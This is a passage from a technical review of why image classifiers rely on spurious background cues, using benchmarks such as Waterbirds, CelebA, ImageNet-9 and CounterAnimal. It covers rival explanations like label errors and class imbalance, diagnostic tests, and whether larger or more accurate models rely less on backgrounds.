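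An analysis of a simplified two-layer network gives a rule for how a cue's strength trades off against its reliability. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product *aμ*, where *a* is the cue's strength in the input and *μ* is the distance of its class averages from the boundary, in standard deviations. A cue that is right 90% of the time has *μ* = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has *μ* = 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other. The derivation assumes a very wide network and uses several approximations, so this number is not a prediction for a ResNet.

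Hermann and colleagues found that a cue's strength did not bias which cue linear networks relied on. This is compatible with the results of Nagarajan and colleagues, who showed that hard examples and unfinished training can still make linear classifiers rely on the spurious cue.

Backgrounds are plausibly highly available cues because they fill so much of the picture. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size using images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the square's colour was the intended cue. When the shapes were sized to give an availability ratio of 4, a ResNet-18 favoured the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable cue.

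They found the same pattern on Waterbirds images in which the bird predicted the training label 99% of the time. As the habitat became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched birds fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, or removing patches or colour from the background, raised accuracy on mismatched birds. In a related result, when Bell and colleagues added noise to the birds in Waterbirds, *K*, their measure of the difficulty caused by the spurious cue, increased.

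### Do these explanations apply to pretrained networks?

Most Waterbirds classifiers start from ImageNet weights, while Scimeca and colleagues trained their networks from random weights. A pretrained network already computes features that help distinguish objects, so the number of parameters needed to learn shape from pixels is a poor guide to how hard a bird is to recognise during fine-tuning.

Pretraining doesn't remove the bias. Hermann and colleagues report that changes to the background's availability also affected ImageNet-pretrained networks. The Waterbirds classifiers in the 2020 study of overparameterisation used fixed features from a pretrained network, and their accuracy on the worst group still fell as they got larger.

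The problem in such networks seems to be largely how the classifier weights features it already has. The early-stopped group DRO network supports this, as does the earlier finding that refitting only the last layer can reduce reliance on backgrounds. The last layer is a linear classifier, so the arguments about small weights and skewed data apply to it more directly than to the whole network. These experiments don't establish how much the role of feature weighting changes with the scale of pretraining.

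Recent measurements also complicate the idea that the habitat is the easier cue. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses a mathematical approximation of network training to estimate availability, or how easy a cue is to use, from 500 Waterbirds training images. The researchers defined the shortcut label in two ways, and early in training the network learned one version faster than the true label and the other more slowly. Availability also rose with the strength of the correlation, so this measure doesn't fully separate how easy a cue is to use from how well it predicts the label. The researchers attribute the complication partly to the large number of landbirds, which acted as another shortcut. Some errors on waterbirds may therefore come from a bias towards predicting "landbird" rather than from the habitat.

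## What else can make a minority group fail?

A network that follows the spurious cue will fail on minority groups, but a network may also fail on them for other reasons. The group's label may be rare, the training set may contain too few images like those in the group, some labels may be wrong, or the images may be harder to recognise. The table shows how several of these problems would affect results on Waterbirds if each acted alone. The last row gives the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for standard training.

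| Problem | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network follows the background | High | Low | Low | High |
| Waterbirds are rare | Low | Low | High | High |
| Mismatched combinations are rare | High | Lowest | Low | High |
| Some landbirds have the label "waterbird" | Somewhat low | Somewhat low | High | High |
| Pasting spoils the images | Low | Low | Low | Low |
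| Measured accuracy | 96.3% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 99.3% |

Harder images are missing from the table because they lower accuracy in whichever group contains them.

### Class imbalance

Only 15% of CelebA's training photographs are labelled "blond", so a network that minimises its average loss does best to predict "dark" when the hair colour is unclear. If this imbalance were the only problem, the network would fail on blond women as often as on blond men. In Liu and colleagues' results, it correctly classifies 89.1% of blond women and 47.2% of blond men, so the rarity of blond hair can't explain the 42-point gap.

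Using gender alone wouldn't produce this pattern either, because the best gender-only rule predicts dark hair for everyone and would score zero on both blond groups. The network must be combining the hair with something that differs between the men's and women's photographs.

The training counts give a rough idea of how much each factor could contribute. Suppose the network estimates how many times more likely the hair in a picture is for a blond person than for a dark-haired one. It should answer "blond" only if this number exceeds the ratio of dark-haired to blond people in training:

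$$\text{everyone: } \frac{138{,}503}{24{,}267} \approx 5.7, \qquad \text{women: } \frac{71{,}629}{22{,}880} \approx 3.1, \qquad \text{men: } \frac{66{,}874}{1{,}387} \approx 48.$$

A network that ignored gender would apply the threshold of 5.7 to everyone, while one that made the best use of gender would need much stronger evidence to classify a man as blond than to classify a woman as blond. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, the rarity of blond hair accounts for 45% of the threshold for men and gender for the other 55%. Real networks may not weigh evidence this well, and the hair may be clearer in one set of photographs than in the other. But the calculation fits Wei and colleagues' finding that much of the lost accuracy can be recovered with a single constant that makes the network answer "blond" more readily.

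Class imbalance explains much less on Waterbirds. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images, so class imbalance alone would lower accuracy for waterbirds on both backgrounds and raise it for landbirds. Yet the network fails on landbirds over water about as often as on waterbirds over land. UrbanCars has equal numbers of urban and country cars, and networks trained on it still fail badly when neither spurious cue matches the car's class.

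A researcher can separate the two explanations by retraining with equal numbers of each class while keeping the label's correlation with the spurious cue. If the rarity of blond hair were the whole problem, the difference in accuracy between blond men and blond women would disappear.

### Too few examples

The training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, which is very few for the number of species they have to represent. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, or about 59 per species, so the 2,663 birds labeled "waterbird" belong to roughly 45 species. On average, each of these species appears over land only once or twice in the training set.

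But only the combination of bird and background is rare. The training set has another 1,057 waterbirds over water, and a network that ignored backgrounds could learn from those what a grebe looks like. If the two sets of birds are otherwise alike, a shortage of one combination can do harm only if the background already affects the network's answers. Scarcity then helps explain why the network follows the background cue and isn't a competing explanation for its failures.

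Jo, Kim and Chae tested something close to this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They restricted the waterbirds on land to waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in training and to seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, in the test. A network trained with group DRO still recognised most of the seabirds on land, although its training images included none. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the ordinary split with the same label corrections.

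A similar change lowered worst-group accuracy much more on CelebA. When the blond men had no glasses in training and all wore glasses in the test, it fell from 89.3% to 59.8% for group DRO and from 91.0% to 56.3% for PDE, another method that uses group labels. CelebA has far more blond men than Waterbirds has waterbirds on land, so a group's size is a poor guide to whether it covers what appears in the test. The change also meant every man with glasses in the training set had dark hair, which may have taught the networks a new spurious cue.

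Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants, a dataset with Waterbirds' group sizes but no usable spurious cue. Its four groups combine the label (animal or plant) with the region the photograph comes from (Asia or Europe). A simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features identified the region no better than chance. With standard training, accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across the four groups, about half the 12.7 points on Waterbirds. Small and unequal groups can therefore produce a noticeable spread without a usable spurious cue. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty and the standard deviation doesn't show whether the spread is between classes or regions.

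The strongest evidence against scarcity as the main cause comes from an experiment that removed data. In the 2020 study of overparameterisation, a large network trained on four CelebA groups of equal size did far better on its worst group than large networks trained on all the images. Balancing the groups discarded 157,000 photographs but kept the same 1,387 blond men, so the improvement can't have come from more information about them. The experiment removed gender and class imbalance together, so it can't separate their effects.

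### Wrong labels in Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues chose the waterbirds by species name, including any species called a "tern". Three landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds: the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. This is probably because a program searched the names for the letters "tern", which also occur in "Eastern" and "Western".

Jo and colleagues credit *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) with reporting the mistake. The mistake still appears in a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which labels the Eastern Towhee a water bird and the Green-tailed Towhee a land bird.

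These three species have about 29 test photographs each, so they make up roughly 87 of the 1,284 test images labelled "waterbird", or 7%. A network trained on Waterbirds can partly learn the mistake, because its training labels contain it too. This is hardest over land, where a towhee looks like any other landbird in a forest. A zero-shot classifier isn't trained on those labels, so it can be marked wrong on either background for correctly classifying a meadowlark as a landbird. In Ranasinghe and colleagues' test, OpenAI's CLIP misclassified 11.7% of waterbirds over water, and more than half of those errors could come from the three species.

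The mistake also produced a puzzling result for Jo and colleagues. Their version used different species in training and test, which should have made it harder, yet group DRO scored 91.7% on it and only 90.6% on the original. Their new minority group contained only real waterfowl and seabirds, so it left out the three landbirds. When they corrected the labels in the original dataset, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% for group DRO and from 90.8% to 95.1% for their own method.

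Correcting the labels removed more than a third of group DRO's errors in the worst group, so small differences between methods that score about 90% on the original labels mean little. For standard training, wrong labels are a minor factor. They affect 7% of the waterbirds, while accuracy is 24 points lower for waterbirds on land than on water. They also can't explain the errors on landbirds over water.

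CUB has other label errors. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that about 4% of its species labels are wrong. Correcting them raised accuracy on the 200-species task by 2 to 3 points for every method tested in the paper. Many of these errors shouldn't matter for Waterbirds, because a gull mislabeled as another gull species is still labeled a waterbird.

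The same applies to ImageNet-9. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that 12.3% of the wildlife images in ImageNet have the wrong label. In the class "kit fox", 92% of the images show young foxes of other species. Merging the classes into broad groups hides many such errors, so they matter more in tests that use all 1,000 classes. Some errors also correlate with the background. In one set of 48 photographs labeled as another species, nearly all show domestic ferrets inside houses. A network trained on such labels may learn to associate the class with house interiors.

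### Ambiguous hair colour in CelebA

Blond hair has no sharp boundary with light brown, so people may disagree about hair colour without anyone making a mistake. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, had two people label 1,000 of the photographs independently. The two labellers disagreed about blond hair in 101 photographs and about gender in 23.

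To check CelebA's labels, the researchers found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces. The two copies had different labels for blond hair in 112 pairs and for gender in 12. Each of the 112 conflicts involves one "blond" and one "not blond" label, so 7% of the 1,606 "blond" labels in these pairs contradict the other copy's label, compared with 1.3% of the "not blond" labels.

Because so few men are blond, even a low error rate could mean that much of that group is mislabeled. If the annotators wrongly marked 0.5% of people without blond hair as blond, about 335 of the 1,387 men labeled blond in the training set would not be blond, or about a quarter. The same error rate among women would affect about 360 of the 22,880 labeled blond, or less than 2%.

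Wu and colleagues found similarly lopsided errors for other rare attributes. In their audit, 43% of the "bald" labels were wrong, compared with 0.4% of the "not bald" labels. They audited only attributes on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded blond hair. *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimates that 85% of CelebA's labels are correct across all attributes, but presents its figures as indications, not exact values.

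Label errors could therefore produce low accuracy on blond men and high accuracy on blond women. A network that uses gender would produce the same pattern, so the four group accuracies can't separate the two explanations. But a network trained with PDE on the same labels scored 91.0% on its worst group, so wrong labels don't make a score of 47% inevitable. They may still contribute to it, because a network that requires strong evidence to classify a man as blond will usually output "dark" when his hair is ambiguous.

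### Harder images in CounterAnimal

In Waterbirds, a script assigned the backgrounds, so a blurred gull should be about as likely as a sharp one to end up over land. In natural photographs, the background can affect how visible the animal is. The CounterAnimal researchers also chose each hard background because a CLIP model did badly on it, which favours photographs that are difficult for any reason.

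Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by removing the backgrounds from both halves of CounterAnimal. If the backgrounds were responsible for the whole difference, accuracy on the two halves should then be about equal. Their main procedure has four steps:

1. Use a segmentation network, which divides an image into separate objects, to produce a mask for each object. Discard masks that are tiny, badly fragmented or spread around most of the image's border.
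2. For each remaining mask, paint everything outside it grey, crop the image to a square around the object and enlarge the crop to full size.
3. Have CLIP classify every crop, and keep the one to which it gives the highest probability of the correct label.
4. Count CLIP's answer for that crop as its answer for the photograph.

Because the third step uses the correct label, the researchers present it as a way to study the images rather than as a usable classifier. They also tried a version that doesn't use the label and instead keeps the crop with the highest average certainty across five CLIP models. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the easy and hard photographs for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

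| Images | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 15.0 points |
| Background removed, crop chosen with the label | 8.5 points |
| Background removed, crop chosen without the label | 8.8 points |

Removing the background closed a little less than half of the gap, but it made almost no difference for some other CLIP models. The gap stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on the DataComp collection and about 6 points for a larger ViT-H/14. It was above 5 points for every model Rubinstein and colleagues tested. They conclude that backgrounds are a factor but may not be the main reason the hard photographs are hard.

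Another test used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input but still receives the background. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence about the photographs because the background could still have caused errors.

The same procedure had a much larger effect on Waterbirds than on CounterAnimal, where more than half of the difference remained. Removing the background with the Waterbirds dataset's own bird masks raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.7%, eliminating about four-fifths of the errors.

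The remaining 8.5 points only approximate how much harder the animals are to recognise, because the crop chosen in step 3 may contain scenery that goes with the label, such as a patch of snow in a polar bear photograph. Such scenery would help mainly on the easy half and so preserve some of the background's effect. In a random sample of 100 Waterbirds images, the procedure chose something other than the bird in only five, and its worst-group accuracy was 96.0%, close to the result with the true masks. It may choose more misleading crops on CounterAnimal, where the animals appear in natural scenes.

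Cropping could make the background look more important than it is. It enlarges the animal as well as removing the scenery, so if the hard photographs show smaller animals, part of the improvement in accuracy comes from enlarging them. To separate the two effects, a researcher could remove the background without cropping, or enlarge the animal and keep its surroundings.

### Size, hidden parts and cut edges

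Small object size alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Fatima and colleagues found that shrinking an object lowers accuracy even on its own background, and that a mismatched background does more damage when the object is small. If the objects in a minority group are smaller, the group will do worse both because small objects are harder to classify and because a mismatched background hurts them more. Comparing it with a majority group will make both effects look like the effect of the background.

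Hidden body parts and unusual poses can have a similar effect. A branch may cover part of a vulture in a tree, and masking out the tree doesn't restore the missing part. Anderson and colleagues found that all five networks trained with the same method misclassified 6% to 9% of CUB's test photographs, or 4% to 7% after the labels were corrected. One example is a Pomarine Jaeger, a seabird, in a pose they think was too rare in training. These networks had to name the species, which is harder than telling waterbirds from landbirds, but the result shows that some photographs are difficult even with their original backgrounds.

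New photographs can also be harder to classify in general. Anderson and colleagues collected up to 100 photographs of each CUB species from iNaturalist, the site that also supplied CounterAnimal. Networks trained on CUB identified only about half of them correctly. The collection was unfiltered and included some pictures of nests or eggs, so different backgrounds explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

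A network may also fail on edited images because it reacts to cut edges or unnatural light. Every bird in Waterbirds has a cut edge, so edges alone would lower accuracy in all four groups. But networks with standard training reach 96% and 99% accuracy on the two groups where bird and background match, so editing can explain little of the failure on the minority groups. Editing could explain more of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-9, where accuracy already falls when the pasted background comes from the right class.

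### The Bayes factor K

Testing each rival explanation separately takes a lot of work. Bell and colleagues' *K* is a quicker but partial check. It compares how well a reweighted network and a standard one predict the worst group's labels. *K* is a form of Bayes factor, which compares how probable the same observations are under two models.

The reweighted network gives each training image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land, so the network gains little by following the background. The published values of *K* are small enough to suggest an average over the *n* images in the worst group:

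$$K = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p_{\text{reweighted}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_{\text{standard}}(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

On that reading, reweighting multiplies the geometric mean probability of the correct label across images by about 11 on CelebA and nearly 4 on Waterbirds.

| Dataset | *K* | Standard deviation of accuracy across groups, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 points |
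| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 points |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 points |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 points |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 points |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 points |
| ImageNet-9 | −0.01 | 0.7 points |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 points |

Reweighting can't add photographs of new birds, correct a label or sharpen a blurred photograph. If one of those problems caused the failure, the reweighted network should do little better than the standard one, and *K* should be near zero. A high *K* is therefore evidence against these causes, but not against class imbalance, which reweighting also corrects.

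When Bell and colleagues replaced the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey, *K* fell as much as it did with complete noise. Noise didn't lower *K* in a version where bird and background were uncorrelated. These checks are also evidence against cut edges as the explanation, since a bird on grey has an edge too.

Harder images can increase cue-following, so the two explanations are not always in competition. For example, noise on the birds raises *K*, because a network gains more from using the spurious cue when the intended one is harder to read in every group. Mutual information, a common measure of how strongly two labels are associated, does not capture this effect because it depends only on how often the labels occur together, not on how easily a network can read each cue.

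*K* changed little when the researchers replaced reweighting with group DRO (a correlation of 0.97) or trained with other learning rates and batch sizes (correlations above 0.9). But it became less able to detect the spurious correlation as they randomly gave more images the wrong group label.

A low *K* is harder to interpret than a high one. The version of ImageNet-9 in this comparison has no background labels, so the nine classes are the groups. Its *K* of −0.01 shows that reweighting the classes doesn't help with the worst class, but it doesn't measure the effect of backgrounds.

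On NICO++, reweighting made the correct labels less likely. The worst group in NICO++ may also be very small. Bell and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% for three methods, which differ by steps of 1/45. Averaging three runs on a group of 15 photographs would give such steps. If the group is that small, chance and a shortage of images could explain much of its low accuracy.

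In Colored MNIST, *K* can be moderate even when the spurious cue causes nearly all of the failure. A quarter of the labels don't match the digit's shape, so even an ideal reweighted network is often wrong. For predictors that make the best use of both cues, the formula gives a *K* of 0.96 if colour matches 85% of the training labels and 0.71 if it matches 80%. The published value, 0.80, is between these. *K* may also be low because reweighting failed to change the network, which can happen when a large network fits every training image.

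### An order of tests

Four tests can narrow down the cause for a particular network. The first two need no retraining, and each makes the next easier to interpret.

1. **Swap the background behind the same object.** Paste each test bird onto several land and several water backgrounds. The species, pose, size and label stay the same, so if the answer consistently changes with the habitat, the network uses the background. This holds even if the label is wrong, because the test looks only for a change in the answer. Comparing different backgrounds of the same type shows how often the answer changes for other reasons. The swap requires masks, which Waterbirds supplies. For datasets without them, a small amount of manual work may be enough: *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* used 287 coarse, hand-drawn masks to train a detector for the whole Waterbirds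 training set. CelebA has no equivalent test, because nobody can cut a person's gender out of a photograph and leave the hair unchanged.

2. **Show the object alone.** Some birds will still get the wrong answer on a matching background. If the network also fails when it sees only the bird, the likely causes are a difficult image, a wrong label or a bias towards the other class. Researchers should try several plain backgrounds and keep the bird's size fixed, because a network can treat an empty background as if it were water, as Chakraborty and colleagues' network may have done.

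3. **Retrain on balanced data of equal size.** Paste the same 4,795 training birds onto new backgrounds so that half of each kind appear over land. The birds, the class proportions and the amount of data don't change. If the gap between backgrounds closes, the original correlation caused it. On CelebA, researchers have to select photographs instead. They could compare 1,387 images from each group with a set of the same total size that is half blond but keeps the usual 6% of men among blond people. The second set would have only 159 blond men, so a fair comparison also needs a small balanced set with 159 images per group. If the network trained on those 636 images does better on blond men than the one trained on 5,548, neither class imbalance nor a shortage of blond men can be the reason.

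4. **Relabel the test images.** At least two people should label them independently, without seeing the network's answers, and then settle their disagreements, as Wu and colleagues' annotators did. They need an option for pictures in which the hair colour or species is unclear. Checking all 180 blond men in CelebA's test set would not take long, but the annotators should also check a random sample from every other group, including photographs that the network classified correctly. If they rechecked only its errors, they could only ever raise its score.

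## Do higher ImageNet accuracy and larger models reduce background reliance?

A more accurate classifier could rely less on backgrounds in three senses. It might extract less information from a background shown alone, lose less accuracy when the background is wrong, or give the background less weight relative to the object. Any of these can happen without the others. A network that improves at recognising everything will recognise more ponds as well as more ducks. It may then make fewer errors when a duck appears on the wrong background because it recognises ducks better, even if it gives the background as much weight as before.

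### Five pretrained networks from 2020

ImageNet-9 measures each of these separately. The table shows the five ImageNet-trained networks that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2020, ordered by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The last column, calculated from their results, is the error rate on random backgrounds divided by the error rate on fitting ones.

| ImageNet accuracy | Only-BG-T | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Error ratio |
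|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 | 1.45 |
| 77.2% | 11.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 | 1.59 |
| 77.6% (ResNet-50) | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 | 1.34 |
| 78.5% | 20.7% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 | 1.48 |
| 80.0% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 | 1.53 |

The most accurate network got more information from backgrounds than the least accurate one. On Only-BG-T, it scored 9.5 points above random guessing, while the least accurate network scored 4.6 points above. Scores didn't rise steadily with accuracy, since the second network scored barely above guessing.

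Wrong backgrounds also misled the most accurate network less often. The background gap fell from 13.6 to 7.8 points, and accuracy on random backgrounds rose by more than 21 points. However, much of this trend depends on the weakest network. Among the four networks with accuracies between 77% and 80%, the gap ranges from 6.0 to 11.9 points, and the ResNet-50 has the smallest gap even though it is not the most accurate.

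Xiao and colleagues fitted lines relating accuracy on each test version to ImageNet accuracy, and all the lines rose. As ImageNet accuracy increased, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose more slowly than accuracy on the three mixed versions, and the gaps between the mixed versions narrowed. They concluded that better models exploit backgrounds more but are also more robust to changes in them.

The table doesn't support the further claim that better networks give backgrounds less weight relative to objects. For every 100 errors on fitting backgrounds, the least accurate network made 145 on random ones and the most accurate made 153, so the ratio didn't fall along with the gap. It may not have changed at all, since the difference is only about one standard error with 4,050 test images.

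### Why the gap can shrink by itself

The gap tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, because fewer images remain close enough to the boundary for a background to change the answer. One way to allow for this is to measure the background's effect on the odds of a correct answer. For the least accurate network, replacing a fitting background with a random one divides the odds by

$$\frac{0.697 / 0.303}{0.561 / 0.439} \approx 1.80.$$

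If a random background also divided the most accurate network's odds of a correct classification by 1.80, those odds would fall from about 5.85 (0.854/0.146) on Mixed-Same to 3.25. This corresponds to an accuracy of 76.5% and a background gap of 8.9 points, compared with the measured gap of 7.8. Higher overall accuracy alone would therefore account for 4.7 of the 5.8 points by which the gap fell.

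This calculation is rough because it treats accuracy over thousands of images as the probability of classifying a typical image correctly. The most accurate network has a measured factor of 1.69, slightly below 1.80, but its error ratio is slightly higher than the weakest network's. The direction of this small change therefore depends on the measure.

The five networks that Xiao and colleagues trained directly on the nine classes, using IN-9L, give a clearer result. From the least to the most accurate, the gap fell from 22.0 to 13.0 points, but the error ratio rose from 1.92 to 2.44 and the effect on the odds rose from a factor of 2.71 to 2.85. The more accurate networks made far fewer mistakes on random backgrounds, but their mistakes on matching backgrounds fell by a larger proportion.

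More recent models show the same pattern. The three vision-language models tested on ImageNet-9 in 2026 made 2.0 to 2.3 times as many errors on random backgrounds as on fitting ones. The classifiers on top of their features were trained on ImageNet-9 photographs, so the IN-9L networks are the closer comparison.

Accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which improved greatly, is the more relevant measure for deploying a classifier where objects often appear in unusual places. The error ratio is more useful for judging whether networks with higher ImageNet accuracy rely less on backgrounds, and in these data it provides no evidence that they do.

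### More photographs and finer classes

The training data might reduce reliance on backgrounds even if higher accuracy alone doesn't. Most dog breeds appear on lawns, so a lawn does little to help a network tell breeds apart. Training on narrow classes such as breeds could therefore force the network to use the object.

Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of finer labels by choosing 16 ImageNet classes within each of the nine broad ones, 144 in all. They trained networks on the same photographs with the labels merged to different degrees, from 144 classes down to nine. The network trained with 144 classes had a background gap of 13.3 points, 2.3 points smaller than the network trained with nine, and was also less accurate on ordinary photographs.

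They then kept the classes fixed and varied the number of training photographs from a quarter to four times the number in ImageNet-9's training set. More photographs raised accuracy on every test version but barely changed the gap. Wrong backgrounds therefore accounted for a larger share of the remaining errors.

The main experiments suggest that data has a larger effect on the gap. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L had a gap about 6 points smaller than the one trained on the Original photographs. But its error ratio was 2.4 instead of 1.8, so the relative effect again did not shrink with the gap. The experiments that varied dataset size used a lower learning rate, which may explain why their results for the gap were different.

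Adversarial training, which teaches networks to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels, did not reduce the gap either. Of the interventions compared, only training on random backgrounds reduced the gap more than pretraining on ImageNet did.

### More accurate, but worse on random backgrounds

Fatima and colleagues (2025) show that higher ImageNet accuracy can even come with greater losses. They tested two versions of ResNet-50, one trained with extra data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training photographs. The table gives results for both versions and two other networks on large, centred objects.

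| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Own background | Random background | Loss | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 65.9% | 46.6% | 19.3 | 1.57 |
| ResNet-50 with augmentation | 80.3% | 72.9% | 45.1% | 27.8 | 2.03 |
| ViT-Base, pretrained as a CLIP model | 81.9% | 71.3% | 46.4% | 24.9 | 1.87 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 85.9% | 79.8% | 67.4% | 12.4 | 1.61 |

Augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 4 points on ordinary photographs and by 7 on objects with their own backgrounds, but slightly lowered it on random backgrounds. When the objects were smaller and centred, the augmented network was more accurate on random backgrounds, but it still lost more accuracy from the change of background than the ordinary one did. Choosing between the two by ImageNet accuracy would therefore favour the network that relies more on the background.

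ConvNeXt-Base is the most accurate and has the smallest loss, as the 2020 trend suggests. But it was trained on a larger version of ImageNet before the standard one, so its architecture may not explain these results. Its error ratio is close to that of the ordinary ResNet-50, although its ImageNet accuracy is almost 10 points higher.

### Do different models share the same biases?

Pasted objects show the effect of a background that nobody would expect to see. To find out whether the results carry over to ordinary photographs, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sorted ImageNet's own images by how strongly they contain spurious cues. Their method has four steps:

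1. Take a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, whose internal features are easier for people to interpret. For each of the 1,000 classes, find the five features that contribute most to its score.
2. Have people look at the images and regions that activate each feature, and decide whether it responds to the object or to something else. Of the 5,000 combinations of class and feature, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes.
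3. Score each photograph by how strongly it activates the spurious features of its class, relative to other photographs of that class.
4. For each of the 357 classes, compare accuracy on the ten validation photographs with the highest scores and the ten with the lowest.

High-scoring otter photographs show plenty of water, while low-scoring ones show otters on land. The spurious features also include objects and human hands, so the test covers more than backgrounds.

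All 89 models in the comparison were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the low-scoring photographs than on the high-scoring ones. Models that were more accurate on the high-scoring photographs were usually also more accurate on the low-scoring ones. That agrees with the rising lines on ImageNet-9, but a strong correlation alone doesn't show whether the accuracy gap between the two sets shrinks as models improve.

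The difference in accuracy had 3.1 times as much variance between classes as between models. Models also tended to have difficulty with the same classes. For an average pair of models, the correlation between their class-by-class differences was 0.69. Wang and colleagues infer that a model's biases depend far more on its training data than on its architecture or training method.

The comparison of variances exaggerates how much more results vary between classes than between models. Each class's figure comes from 20 photographs, while each model's comes from more than 7,000, so chance adds more variation between classes. The models were also tested on the same 20 photographs per class, so an unusually difficult photograph can make their results agree. All the models except the CLIP models were trained on ImageNet. Their agreement is consistent with the idea that data matter most, but testing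 that idea directly would require changing the data.

An average over classes can also hide strong cues. In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious cue was *present*. The most extreme was "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 points lower on photographs showing a lot of the car, probably because the models named the car instead. Across the five most extreme classes, 80% of the photographs that scored high for the cue contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of those that scored low. In such cases the model may correctly name another object and be marked wrong only because the label allows one answer.

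### CLIP models against ImageNet-trained models

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, zero-shot CLIP models did better on photographs with low spuriosity scores than their accuracy on high-scoring ones would predict. On CounterAnimal, however, ImageNet-trained classifiers generally did better than CLIP models.

The two comparisons may disagree because an ImageNet-trained network determined which photographs counted as difficult in the first, and a CLIP model did so in the second. Each type of model did worse on the test it was used to design, and the CounterAnimal ranking reversed when an ImageNet-trained network chose the backgrounds. Neither test can therefore show which type of model relies less on backgrounds.

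Model size and training data both seem to affect how CLIP models perform on CounterAnimal. Small ViT-B/32 models that played no part in choosing the backgrounds lost about 24 points of accuracy on the hard photographs, while OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 lost 15. The same architecture trained on the filtered DataComp collection lost about 10, and a still larger ViT-H/14 lost about 6. Removing the background barely changed the last two figures, so most of those losses probably came from photographs that were harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

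### The 2026 study of 194 models

In July 2026, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos published a much larger comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, which tested 194 public vision-language models from 16 families. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the weights adjusted during training). Their training data came from 24 collections, each with 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images.

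All the tests were zero-shot. The models chose between descriptions of blond and other hair on CelebA, and between descriptions of urban and country cars on UrbanCars. None of the models had trained on these benchmarks' skewed training sets, so any reliance on gender, backgrounds or neighbouring objects came from their original training data.

The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

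| | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Many of these models divide a picture into small squares called patches, so a model that uses more patches processes the picture in finer detail.

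ImageNet accuracy predicts worst-group accuracy fairly well on CelebA but poorly on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars, where random guessing would get about 50% in every group. The number of parameters had almost no relation to the UrbanCars results.

Sarridis and colleagues describe this as the usual benefits of size breaking down as the biases become more complex. CelebA has one labelled spurious cue and UrbanCars has two. But CelebA also uses unedited portraits while UrbanCars uses pasted cars, and their cues are unrelated, so comparing these two datasets can't show that the number of cues explains the difference.

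The results for each kind of UrbanCars image are more informative about backgrounds. The correlation between accuracy and the number of parameters was 0.52 when both the background and the neighbouring object matched the car, and 0.49 when only the background was wrong. It fell to 0.25 when only the neighbouring object was wrong, and to 0.16 when both were. Larger models therefore tended to do better almost as consistently with a mismatched background as with no mismatch. The weak overall result has more to do with the neighbouring object, such as a cow or fire hydrant, than with the background.

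Larger models were also more accurate when the background matched, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether accuracy rose faster with matching or mismatched backgrounds. These results therefore don't establish that larger models rely less on the background. The same limitation applies to the number of training images, whose correlation with accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.61 for all four kinds of image.

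### Larger models with everything else equal

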